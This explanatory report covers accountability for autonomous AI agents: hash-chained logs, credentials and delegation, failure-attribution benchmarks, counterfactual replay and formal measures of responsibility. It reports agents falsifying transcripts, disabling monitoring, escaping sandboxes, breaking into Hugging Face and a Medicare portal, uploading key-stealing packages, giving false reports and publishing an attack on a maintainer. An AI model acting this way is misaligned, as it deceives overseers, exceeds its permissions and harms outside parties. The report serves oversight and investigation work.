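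The log needs to include every version of the instruction and when each agent received it, so that nobody accuses a helper of ignoring a rule it never got. It should also include any summary the harness makes of earlier steps, since the summary may have dropped part of the original instruction.

The company should record what a permission actually allowed, which may be more than people believed. At PocketOS, recording the key as "the web address key" would have hidden the fact that it could delete the database.

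For an approval, the log should keep the request exactly as the approver saw it and the times she opened and answered it. In the earlier example of the auditor and report.csv, a note recording only that the user approved the transfer would look like consent to sending raw invoice data. The stored request would show that nothing on the screen mentioned raw data.

The log should also record actions that change nothing. A log of changes alone would not show that OpenAI's agents read stored secrets on 19 July.

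### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A log is weak evidence if the company under investigation can rewrite it without being detected. A hash chain reveals rewriting by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64-character fingerprints.

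In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose the week's run produces 20,000 entries, and someone at the company later changes entry 11,482 to read "approved by the IT manager". The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they calculate a new one, entry 11,483 no longer matches either, because its fingerprint depends on the old one. But they can make the whole log consistent again by recalculating the 8,519 fingerprints from the altered entry to the end, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second.

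The tampering changes the last fingerprint, so an auditor who received a copy of the original on Friday evening can detect the tampering by comparing the two. Without a copy outside the company's control, the chain proves very little.

How often the company sends out a copy also matters. If it sends one only at the end of the week, someone could rewrite Monday's entries on Thursday and nobody would notice. With hourly copies, someone could rewrite an entry unnoticed only until the next copy goes out, at most an hour later. The first copy that fails to match also shows which hour the altered entry falls in. A week of hourly copies comes to 168 fingerprints, or about 11,000 characters. The company can safely give them to outsiders because nobody can read customer data out of them.

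The chain shows only that nobody changed the entries after the copy went out, so they may still be false or incomplete. If the agent reports that it checked the privacy flags when it didn't, the chain preserves the false report. An action that nobody recorded has no fingerprint. A company could even keep two logs from the start, each with a valid chain, and show investigators the more flattering one, unless all the outsiders receive the same fingerprints. A fingerprint also doesn't reveal who wrote an entry. Identifying the writer requires a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

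### Keeping the log away from the agent

A log is more likely to have false or missing entries if the agent can write or edit it. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts and were able to switch monitoring off, and Replit's agent gave its user a false report about his data. An agent's account of its own work is worth keeping, but investigators should treat it like a statement from a witness with an interest in the outcome.

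A safer arrangement is to have a separate program between the agent and its tools record each request and reply as it passes. The agent's account should not be able to edit or delete entries or stop the recording. The log should be on a machine where the agent has no login, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a shared system they were only supposed to fetch software from.

Such a program can record only what passes through it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the software store, so a recorder that covered only the approved routes could have missed much of what they did online. Investigators can find gaps like this by comparing the log with records the agent had no part in making, such as those of network traffic or receipts from outside services.

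The company also has to decide whether the agent should keep working when recording fails. If it continues, the record may lack an entry that someone later needs. If it stops, a full disk can halt a week's work. A gap may be acceptable for an agent that only reads public documents, but an agent that can delete records or send letters should probably stop.

### Four months to trace the RubyGems packages

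Even a perfect log doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know whose log to ask for. RubyGems, a public store of software packages for the programming language Ruby, had this problem on 11 and 12 May 2026, when newly created accounts uploaded over 2,000 packages. Some contained code for stealing other users' keys. RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages and closed new registrations for four days. Security companies were puzzled because the packages were fetching information that was already public on British local government websites.

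Four months later, on 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to agents inside OpenAI. They worked from the public packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". An AI-text detector classified the packages they tested as entirely AI-generated, but they acknowledge that this doesn't point to OpenAI in particular.

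The package names are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone can put "oai" in a name, including someone who wants to embarrass OpenAI. In a blog post, Willison (2026) finds the packages' behavior more convincing. They fetched files much as a group of agents that had taken over a wiki had done, with similar targets and similar tricks, and OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

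OpenAI then confirmed the RubyGems activity as well, saying its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for "benign tasks", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. RubyGems stressed that it couldn't prove from its own data that AI agents had made the packages, according to *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. RubyGems had found no evidence that the attempts to steal keys succeeded.

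Kitts and colleagues understand from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI never told them it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it found the attack and decided not to contact RubyGems. OpenAI needed better ways to search its records if the first explanation is true, but better records would have made no difference to RubyGems if the second is.

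If the packages had carried an identifier that RubyGems could verify, RubyGems could have called OpenAI in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The call might not have changed anything, since one of OpenAI's own teams noticed forbidden internet access later that month and training continued.

### Credentials that lead back to a person

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses three ways to see what AI agents are doing: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Unlike a watermark, which is a hidden mark in AI-generated text or images, it also applies to what an agent does through outside tools and services. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should support identifiers that also indicate which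 developer is accountable.

The developer's name would have been enough in the RubyGems case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It would be less useful to the woman whose address leaked, since the company that trained the model may have thousands of business customers. Public information about agent products can't identify the customer behind a particular run. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), for example, documents 30 widely used products, including how much autonomy they have and how they interact with other systems, which could help a company choose an agent.

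An identifier that an agent declares for itself is no more reliable than "oai" in a package name. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a stricter test. An outside service must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions it is trying to take.

The paper compares the mechanism to how people already let a calendar application read their calendars. The user creates a digital authorisation for a particular agent, the agent presents it to a service, and the service checks that it is genuine and covers the request. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes proposals to build this on two existing standards, OAuth 2.0, which lets an application use someone's account without the password, and OpenID Connect, which confirms who the user is. If the service also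 records the authorisation, it can later tell the right company which run to look up.

Several companies have published protocols for agents that buy things. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate that includes a fingerprint of the transaction, so an agent can't use a mandate for a £40 lamp to buy a £400 one. The protocol also returns receipts. Visa's protocol lets a merchant check which agent it is dealing with, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. Someone could still present a genuine mandate twice, so researchers have proposed an addition to Google's protocol that makes each mandate valid only once.

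Credentials can also lead to the wrong person. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with its users' logins, and anyone who relied on the account names alone would have suspected those users first. A credential is harder to misuse if the agent must also prove that it holds a matching secret key, because a thief then needs both. But this doesn't help if the misbehaving agent legitimately holds both.

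### Passing authority from one agent to another

Several agents may come between the person and the final action, and each handover needs its own record. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two parts of the task: identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

At the hearing-aid company, the IT manager might allow the main agent to merge, delete and send records until Friday. The main agent then gives the helper permission only to send addresses. Cryptographic credentials can prevent the helper from expanding this into permission to delete, and any agent the helper starts from having more authority than the helper. But as the survey notes, a model may choose which permissions to hand over. The main agent could give the helper all of its own permissions, and the credentials would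 still be valid.

A delegation chain can also branch. Suppose the accounts department uses the same mailing helper to send invoices. When the IT manager withdraws the main agent's authority on Thursday, it isn't obvious whether the helper should stop. VERA, one of the systems in the survey, keeps a shared agent's access open as long as one independent line of authority remains valid, so the helper would keep sending invoices.

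This is usually sensible, because one department's decision shouldn't halt another's work. But in an emergency, the IT manager may think she has stopped the helper when she has revoked only one of its two lines of authority. To avoid this mistake, she needs a current map of the delegation chains as well as a log of them.

Investigators also need to know what an agent was allowed to do at the time of the harm, because its permissions may have changed since. The protocol in *Provable Authority* checks an agent against the same versioned record of authority that governs the company's human staff. If the agent caused harm on Wednesday and someone changed its permissions on Friday, an investigator could still look up Wednesday's version.

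The protocol checks this record each time another party relies on the agent's authority. It reserves part of any overall limit before issuing a single-use credential, so if two helpers try to spend the last £500 of a budget at the same moment, only one gets the credential. The approach depends on companies keeping the record up to date, which many find difficult even for employees who have changed jobs.

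### The operator who stayed anonymous

These schemes work best with operators who are willing to be found. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

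In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says a reader showed him how to extract the agent's public activity from GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity suggests that no single person was typing throughout, but an operator could have ordered the attack with one message, and Shambaugh accepts that it was still unclear whether one had.

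The agent's own statements were little help. In one comment, it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments with maintainers and that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and to prove control of the agent by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. Such a test can show that someone controls an agent without revealing that person's identity. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He apologised, called the project a social experiment, and claimed that he had neither initiated the attack nor read it before the agent published it. He had let the agent run for six more days after it published the attack.

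The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Even if every provider had kept perfect logs, an investigator would still have had to identify the providers, obtain their records and combine them.

Shambaugh believes the operator's claim that the attack was unplanned, but he has little means of checking it. The operator published the file that shaped the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. OpenClaw agents can edit such files themselves, so Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history. Unless someone stored a fingerprint of the file when the agent wrote the post, nobody can prove that the published version is the one the agent was using.

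### What OpenAI knew about Medicare in August

In the Medicare case, the developer had the records and the delay came afterwards. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

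OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the country's cyber security officials heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

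The agent needed no account or password, according to OpenAI's email. It made the server carry out instructions sent through the server's public interface, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

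Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. An identifier attached to the agent's requests would have told Services Australia whom to call if its staff had noticed something odd in June, but it wouldn't have alerted them to the breach. Only OpenAI could search the records of the run, and nobody in the Australian government knew there was a reason to ask about them.

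### Privacy

A complete log of the hearing-aid company's run could contain 80,000 customers' addresses, and perhaps details of their hearing. This would create a second copy of the data the company is supposed to protect, and thieves would have reason to target it. *Visibility into AI Agents* also raises the concern that collecting large amounts of information about agents could concentrate power. Whoever holds the logs of a popular agent can learn a lot about the people who use it.

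*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* notes that researchers have protected privacy by giving agents test tasks. Test tasks are a good way to study how agents behave, but they can't explain what an agent did to a particular customer.

The company can reduce the risk by logging less personal data. For most entries, a record number and the names of the changed fields would be enough. Where the company needs the content too, it can encrypt the content, limit who holds the key, and delete the data when the retention period ends. The law sets that period for some systems.

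A company can delete personal data without breaking a hash chain if it stores the data separately and puts only its fingerprint in the chain. This is the usual approach, because removing an old entry from the chain would break every fingerprint after it. If a customer asks the company to erase her address, it can delete the stored address and leave the chain intact. The software should add a long random number to the address before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the address. Otherwise someone could guess her address, calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matched the one in the chain.

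A log of approvals also records how an employee spends her day, including how many seconds she spends on each request. This can protect her from unfair blame, but her manager could use it to push her to work faster. Restricting the use of these entries to investigations would keep most of the benefit.

### Cost and trade secrets

Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for an ordinary company. If each of the 20,000 rounds in the example takes 50 kilobytes, the whole week takes one gigabyte. Even a billion runs of one megabyte each would cost about $20,000 a month to store, assuming two cents per gigabyte per month.

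Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. In the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the AI credits cost roughly $300 per transcript. It is probably better for a company to store nearly everything for a short time and save money by reading less of it than to keep full transcripts only for runs that look dangerous. The Medicare agent was doing research on public spending, which few people would have considered dangerous.

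Developers have a better argument in trade secrecy, because a transcript can reveal to competitors how a company trains its models and what its hidden instructions contain. This is a reason to limit who reads the transcript, but not to avoid keeping it. The developer can give outsiders only the fingerprints and open the full record to a regulator or an independent investigator under a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in, when it let the investigators read far more than they could publish. But the public then has to trust the people who saw the rest.

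Many questions about a run don't require the model's reasoning. The sample entry for the mailing helper, for example, shows who gave the instruction, who granted the permission and where the addresses went, and it contains none of the developer's secrets.

### Operators who refuse to comply

Anyone with a suitable computer can run a freely available model, and nobody can make that person keep a log or attach an identifier. Shambaugh points out that the large AI companies' safety measures don't reach open models on people's own machines. He wants rules for identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, with platforms required to enforce them.

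Platforms have some power here because an agent needs an account to publish a package or a blog post. They could let agents with verified credentials work normally and limit new accounts without such credentials to a few uploads a day. This limit would have slowed the flood of packages at RubyGems, but the agents there bypassed the email check and created accounts in bulk, so they might have spread the packages over more accounts.

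Stricter identity checks would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a whistleblower or a programmer who doesn't want her name online. A platform that can't tell an undeclared agent from a person has to check both. As a compromise, a trusted organisation could hold the operator's name and reveal it only under a legal order, while the platform sees only a number. Number plates work this way, and such a system would have let Shambaugh pursue a claim without exposing every hobbyist who runs an agent.

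Some operators will still evade such a system, but two of the three cases here involved OpenAI, which had a security team, a legal department and full control over its agents. OpenAI could have attached an identifier to the agents' approved web requests and recorded any traffic that left by another route.

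## Can it be worked out which step, agent or person caused the harm?

A complete log shows an investigator what happened in a run, but she still has to work out what caused the harm. At the hearing-aid company, the letter followed from a matching rule, thousands of merges, a transfer of addresses and several human decisions. Reading 20,000 rounds to find the ones that mattered could take weeks, so researchers have tried automated failure attribution, in which an AI model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the agent and the step at fault.

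### Can a model find the mistake?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that much of the later work uses. It contains 184 runs in which several agents worked together to answer a question and failed. The runs come from 127 systems. An algorithm designed all but one of these systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. People designed the other one, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

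Three experts labelled each run with the agent most responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. They decided by reading the logs and checking the websites the agents had visited. The work took them 84 hours, or almost half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

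The researchers then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three ways. These averages cover both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | How the model reads the transcript | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole transcript in one go | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake it sees | 32.1% | 14.2% |
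| Binary search | Picks the half with the mistake, then halves again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | Doesn't read it | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole transcript at once works best for finding the responsible agent, but it does worse than guessing at finding the step. On the longest transcripts, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

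The methods did better when their answers were combined across runs. For the hand-built system, all three correctly picked the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive mistakes most often. This helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it is poor evidence about who caused a particular harm.

### Better scores, mostly on short runs

Newer methods find the right step much more often. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, found it in 46% of the short runs in Who&When and 29% of the hand-built system's runs. *DeFA* (2026) found it in 52.7% of runs across the whole benchmark, but in only 17.2% of runs of 33 to 130 steps.

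In *ReCast* (2026), even a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found the right step in only 19% of the hand-built system's runs when it read them step by step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) investigates whether models detect the mistake internally but fail to report it.

The highest score, DeFA's 80.3%, comes from Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers created by planting one error in each run. Real failures often involve several mistakes. The runs also average only 7.5 steps, while an agent working for a week takes thousands.

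*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of long runs, with 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps. In one of them, an agent planning a trip mistook nightly hotel prices for the price of the whole two-night stay. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities, but the hotel error stayed in the plan. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps followed the decisive mistake.

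The researchers' own method found the exact step in 24.1% of these runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It named the right role, such as planner or checker, in 51.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40.3%. Five earlier methods found the exact step in between 2.8% (FALAT) and 13.2% of the runs. With the same model, these five had scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so length may explain only part of the drop.

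People also struggle to identify which step caused a failure in a long run. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because they remained ambiguous. The low agreement suggests that a failure in a long run often has no single step that everyone would call the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts several steps as causes of one failure and has models give a reason for each.

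These methods also can't identify anyone who isn't in the transcript. In LongRCA Bench, the answer has to be one of the recorded roles. At the hearing-aid company, a method with a perfect score would identify the agent that adopted the matching rule, but not the IT manager who let addresses go to the mailing firm without approval.

### Cause or coincidence?

A model that reads a transcript to find the cause of a failure may pick a step that is common in failed runs but doesn't cause them to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the transcript isn't enough to distinguish such a step from a real cause. They cite a study of 150 runs in which poor checking of results, a supposed cause of failure, was also common in successful runs. The same objection applies to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, which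 relied on a model's labels of finished transcripts to conclude that early mistakes build up in long runs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, an existing set of safety tests for agents. In the 9,199 successful attacks they analysed, harmful instructions reached the agent through an outside service or a local file. Outside services carried the instructions in 84.9% of these attacks, but also in 84.6% of the test tasks. The first figure therefore mostly reflects the design of the tests rather than any special danger from outside services.

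To show that a step caused a harm, an investigator has to change it and see what happens. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the system to its state just before the step, replaces the agent's action with another, and lets the agent carry on by itself. It then repeats the process with the original action, because a model often makes different choices when it runs again and might avoid the harm by luck. The effect of the step is the difference between the two:

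effect = share of replays without harm after the change − share of replays without harm after the original action

Suppose the investigator replays events from Monday morning 20 times, giving the hearing-aid company's agent a stricter matching rule, and no wrong letter goes out in 18 of the replays. She then runs 20 replays with the original rule, and no wrong letter goes out in 6. The stricter rule raises the share of replays without a wrong letter from 30% to 90%, an effect of 60 percentage points. If she had run only the replays with the stricter rule, she would have overestimated how much the rule mattered.

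*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns the model's decision at one step and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. It can also estimate the combined effect of several steps, which helps when two mistakes cause harm only together. The evidence for this method so far comes from artificial examples where the right answer was known in advance.

An investigator also has to decide what to restore. She could correct only the agent's notes on Tuesday, which tests the effect of the notes alone, or also correct Monday's wrong merges in the database, which tests the full effect of the mistake. The difference can be large. In a test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from clean code, but 36.5% when they continued from code left by earlier tasks.

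### Why a replay may not match the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether they could restore a system exactly. They used a fixed program instead of a model, so the agent's choices were not random, but its tools failed at random, as real services sometimes do. They saved the system at 24 points, restored it from each one and compared what followed with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 replays differed from the original run. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did.

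The saved copies matched the original by every check the researchers had built in, and replays of the same copy always agreed with one another. But not all replays matched the original, because the copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved and restored this position too, all 24 replays matched. The final result was the same in every case even before the fix, so an investigator who looked only at results would have missed the problem. Nobody has measured how often such differences change what a real model does.

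Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often an unchanged replay matches the original run, and found no existing method for which researchers do so. Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. An investigator then has to run many replays and compare how often harm occurs, as in the example with the matching rule.

Replaying a long run many times takes a lot of agent time. If an investigator suspects five steps and runs 20 replays with each step changed and 20 with it unchanged, she needs 200 replays. If each takes three days, that is 600 days of agent work. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids rerunning the full task, partly because of the time it takes and partly because later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the changed step. It edits only what the agent sees at one decision point.

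The outside world's responses are harder to reproduce. The investigator can't ask the mailing firm to post the letters again, so she needs a program that imitates the firm. The program can repeat the firm's recorded replies, but if the changed step leads the agent to ask a new question, she has to invent the reply. ReplayRCA avoids this by working only in environments that always respond to the same action in the same way, and it checks that every recorded result repeats exactly before it changes anything.

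Replaying the Hugging Face break-in would be much harder still. The agents used logins that Hugging Face has since replaced, and they responded to messages from hundreds of other agents. OpenAI has ended all use of the model that led the attack, and a replay would require running that dangerous model again on a copy of Hugging Face's systems.

A replay also can't show what people would have done. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether an approval gate would have stopped the addresses from leaving the company. She can make the agent pause in the replay, but she has to guess whether the IT manager would have refused. Most people in Anthropic's test approved a clearly dangerous command, so she could greatly overstate the effect of the missing gate if she assumes that the IT manager would have noticed the mistake.

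### How much responsibility does each person have?

Changing one decision at a time can also give the wrong answer when several people could have caused the same harm. Suppose three reviewers all approve a harmful action, and it would have taken two refusals to stop it. If only one of them had refused, the harm would still have happened, so no single reviewer's vote made a difference. It would be odd to conclude that none of them was responsible.

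The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, published in 2004, solve this with a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before this person's choice became decisive. If two refusals were needed, one other reviewer would have to refuse before a given reviewer's vote was decisive, so k is 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2. If one refusal was enough, each vote was already decisive, so k is 0 and each reviewer scores 1. Anyone whose choice did not contribute to the harm scores 0.

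| Refusals needed to stop the harm | How the reviewers voted | Score of each approver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All three approved | 1 | 3 |
| Two | All three approved | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Three | All three approved | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | Two approved, one refused | 1 | 2 |

The totals differ because the scores measure how close each person came to being decisive. They aren't shares of a fixed amount, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide a bill. The scores also fall when more refusals are needed to block a decision. Under majority rule, that number grows with the number of voters, so in a vote of 1,001 to 0 each voter scores 1/501. A company that decides by majority could therefore lower everyone's score by adding reviewers who approve everything.

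Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the scores broadly match how people assign responsibility. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the idea to agents that make a series of decisions, a setting closer to that of agents that run for long periods. In this version, an agent's score also depends on how large a part its own actions play in the cause.

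Which step, agent or person counts as the cause depends on how the investigator describes the events. Suppose two helper agents send the same wrong addresses to the mailing firm, which uses the first list and ignores the second. The first helper caused the letters to go to the wrong addresses, although the second helper's list would have had the same effect if the first had not been sent. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility gives the first helper 1/2 and the second 0, but only if the investigator's description includes which list arrived first. Without that detail, both helpers look like causes. This is a practical reason to record exact times and receipts.

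*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a further refinement that considers what is normal, since people tend to single out unusual events as causes. On this view, the agent's odd matching rule is a better candidate for the cause than the mailing firm, which posted its letters as usual.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define blame as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to bear before she acted, given what she knew or should have known. Their example is a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets scores 1 for responsibility and the others 0, but each scores 1/10 for blame. A supervisor whose approval alone let a harmful request through would also score 1 for responsibility. If she had good reason to think that one request in 200 was harmful, she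 would score 0.005 for blame.

The measure gives her the same low score whether she checked the request properly or approved it without looking. The score makes sense in the first case but seems much too low in the second. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, and accept that moral judgement needs both.

### A proposal to calculate shares

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to turn causal evidence into shares that add up to one. They define provenance as a record of how each component and party influenced a run. The record has to make each party's contribution measurable and traceable to that party while the agent is still working, so that someone can step in.

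Under one proposal, a party's causal contribution is the chance of harm in the actual run minus the chance of harm if that party's decisions were removed or neutralised. Its share of responsibility is proportional to that contribution if a reasonably informed party in the same role should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. A company therefore can't lower its share by avoiding information it ought to have had.

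Suppose the AI company's contribution to the leak of the address is 0.3, the hearing-aid company's is 0.6 and the mailing firm's is also 0.6. Only the first two should have foreseen such a leak, so the mailing firm bears no responsibility and the hearing-aid company bears twice as much as the AI company.

Any share that no party receives goes to institutions, such as regulators or certification bodies, that could have closed the gap and failed to. But the formula doesn't set the size of this remainder. The two companies could get a third and two-thirds, or 10% and 20% with the other 70% going to institutions. Both splits satisfy the stated conditions. It is also unclear who should bear the remainder if no institution failed in its duty.

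Awkwardly, this way of measuring contributions gives a company with careless staff a lower score for having no approval gate than it gives a company with careful staff. If the IT manager would have approved nearly everything, a gate would hardly have lowered the chance of harm, so the company's decision to do without one counts as a small contribution.

Hu and colleagues built monitors that estimate the risk of failure while an agent is working. On four benchmarks, the monitors beat random guessing and a language model used without special training. One monitor sorts the behaviour of web-browsing agents into states that a person can read. For example, the state "misaligned search query" has a 0.51 risk of failure and typically appears a quarter of the way through a run.

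Such a monitor could be a useful alarm, but its warnings are weak evidence of who is responsible. The researchers trace this state back to a developer who failed to set limits on searches, but the risk score shows only that runs with such queries often fail. This is the kind of evidence Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about. The benchmarks also measure failed tasks rather than harm. Hu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and treat their measure of causal contribution as a target to approximate.

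They also expect people to disagree about how to weigh legal, moral and professional duties, so they propose setting the weights openly for each deployment, before anything goes wrong. This would at least expose the disagreement, though the company that sets the weights may also be the one later held accountable for any harm.

### A proof that no fair allocation exists?

The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, published in April 2026, makes a stronger claim. It holds that once agents are autonomous enough, no method of assigning responsibility can be fair and complete at the same time. The theorem requires four properties:

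- **Attributability:** only those who helped to cause an outcome can be responsible for it.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share of responsibility can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party must have more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** all the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic agent might inform a treatment agent, a doctor might review the treatment agent's advice, and the doctor's response might then change what the diagnostic agent does next. If the agents' work passes to people and nothing feeds back to the agents, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are.

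It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying the share of its choices that comes from its own policy, rather than from human direction, by the share of its internal state that nobody else can predict. If these shares are 0.875 and 0.8, the agent's autonomy is 0.7. Whether the theorem applies depends on a, the lowest autonomy among the agents in such loops.

The proof is short once one accepts its assumptions. Take an outcome that depends only on the n parties in the smallest loop. By attributability, only they can share responsibility for it. Each of them has to predict what an autonomous agent will do, so the proof limits their foresight to 1 − a. By the foreseeability bound, no share can be larger than this, and all the shares together can't exceed n × (1 − a). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

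a > 1 − 1/n

With three parties, the threshold is about 0.67. If the lowest autonomy is 0.7, the three shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves a tenth that no party can take. This contradiction doesn't depend on non-vacuity.

The threshold rises with the number of parties, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten. This is the opposite of the problem of many hands, because each additional party has some foresight of its own and so can take a share of the responsibility.

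### Does the theorem fit real cases?

Its weakest assumption is the foreseeability bound. Suppose a driver takes a corner far too fast, with a one in a hundred chance of hitting a pedestrian, and hits one. The bound limits his responsibility to 1%, although most people would hold him fully responsible because he knowingly took a risk he could easily have avoided. The shares can't add up to 1 here either, even though the example involves no AI or feedback loop. The contradiction seems to come from treating a probability as a limit on responsibility, so it is not specific to autonomous agents.

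The example also casts doubt on the more reassuring half of the theorem, that a fair allocation always exists below the threshold. The proof of that half assumes that the foresight of everyone involved adds up to at least 1, which often won't be true for rare accidents.

The theorem requires a feedback loop, which some cases lack. The hearing-aid company's agent worked for days without correction from a person, so the theorem doesn't apply to the leak, even though responsibility for it is hard to assign.

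The Hugging Face case fits the theorem somewhat better, because OpenAI's staff repaired the software store and restarted the test, and the agents then found a new way out. But the theorem covers outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, and the break-in also depended on a flaw in JFrog's software and on Hugging Face users who had exposed their logins. The proof also assumes that the people and agents in the loop settle into a stable pattern, whereas OpenAI's agents went from leaving messages to taking over servers within days.

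Nobody has measured the kind of autonomy that the theorem requires in a real deployment. Two of the theorem's three worked examples, about doctors and financial trading, use invented values and fall below the threshold. The third, about democratic government, has no feedback loop, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem's 3,000 simulated cases confirm that the computer program follows the formulas, but they aren't evidence about real companies.

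The claim that transparency can't solve the problem also needs qualifying, because monitoring can help if people see the results before they act. A log that they read only afterwards doesn't improve their foresight. In this model, making an agent's internal state easier to predict reduces its autonomy by definition. If better monitoring lowers the second number in the example from 0.8 to 0.7, the agent's autonomy falls from 0.7 to about 0.61, which is below the threshold for three parties.

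### Holding people responsible without foresight

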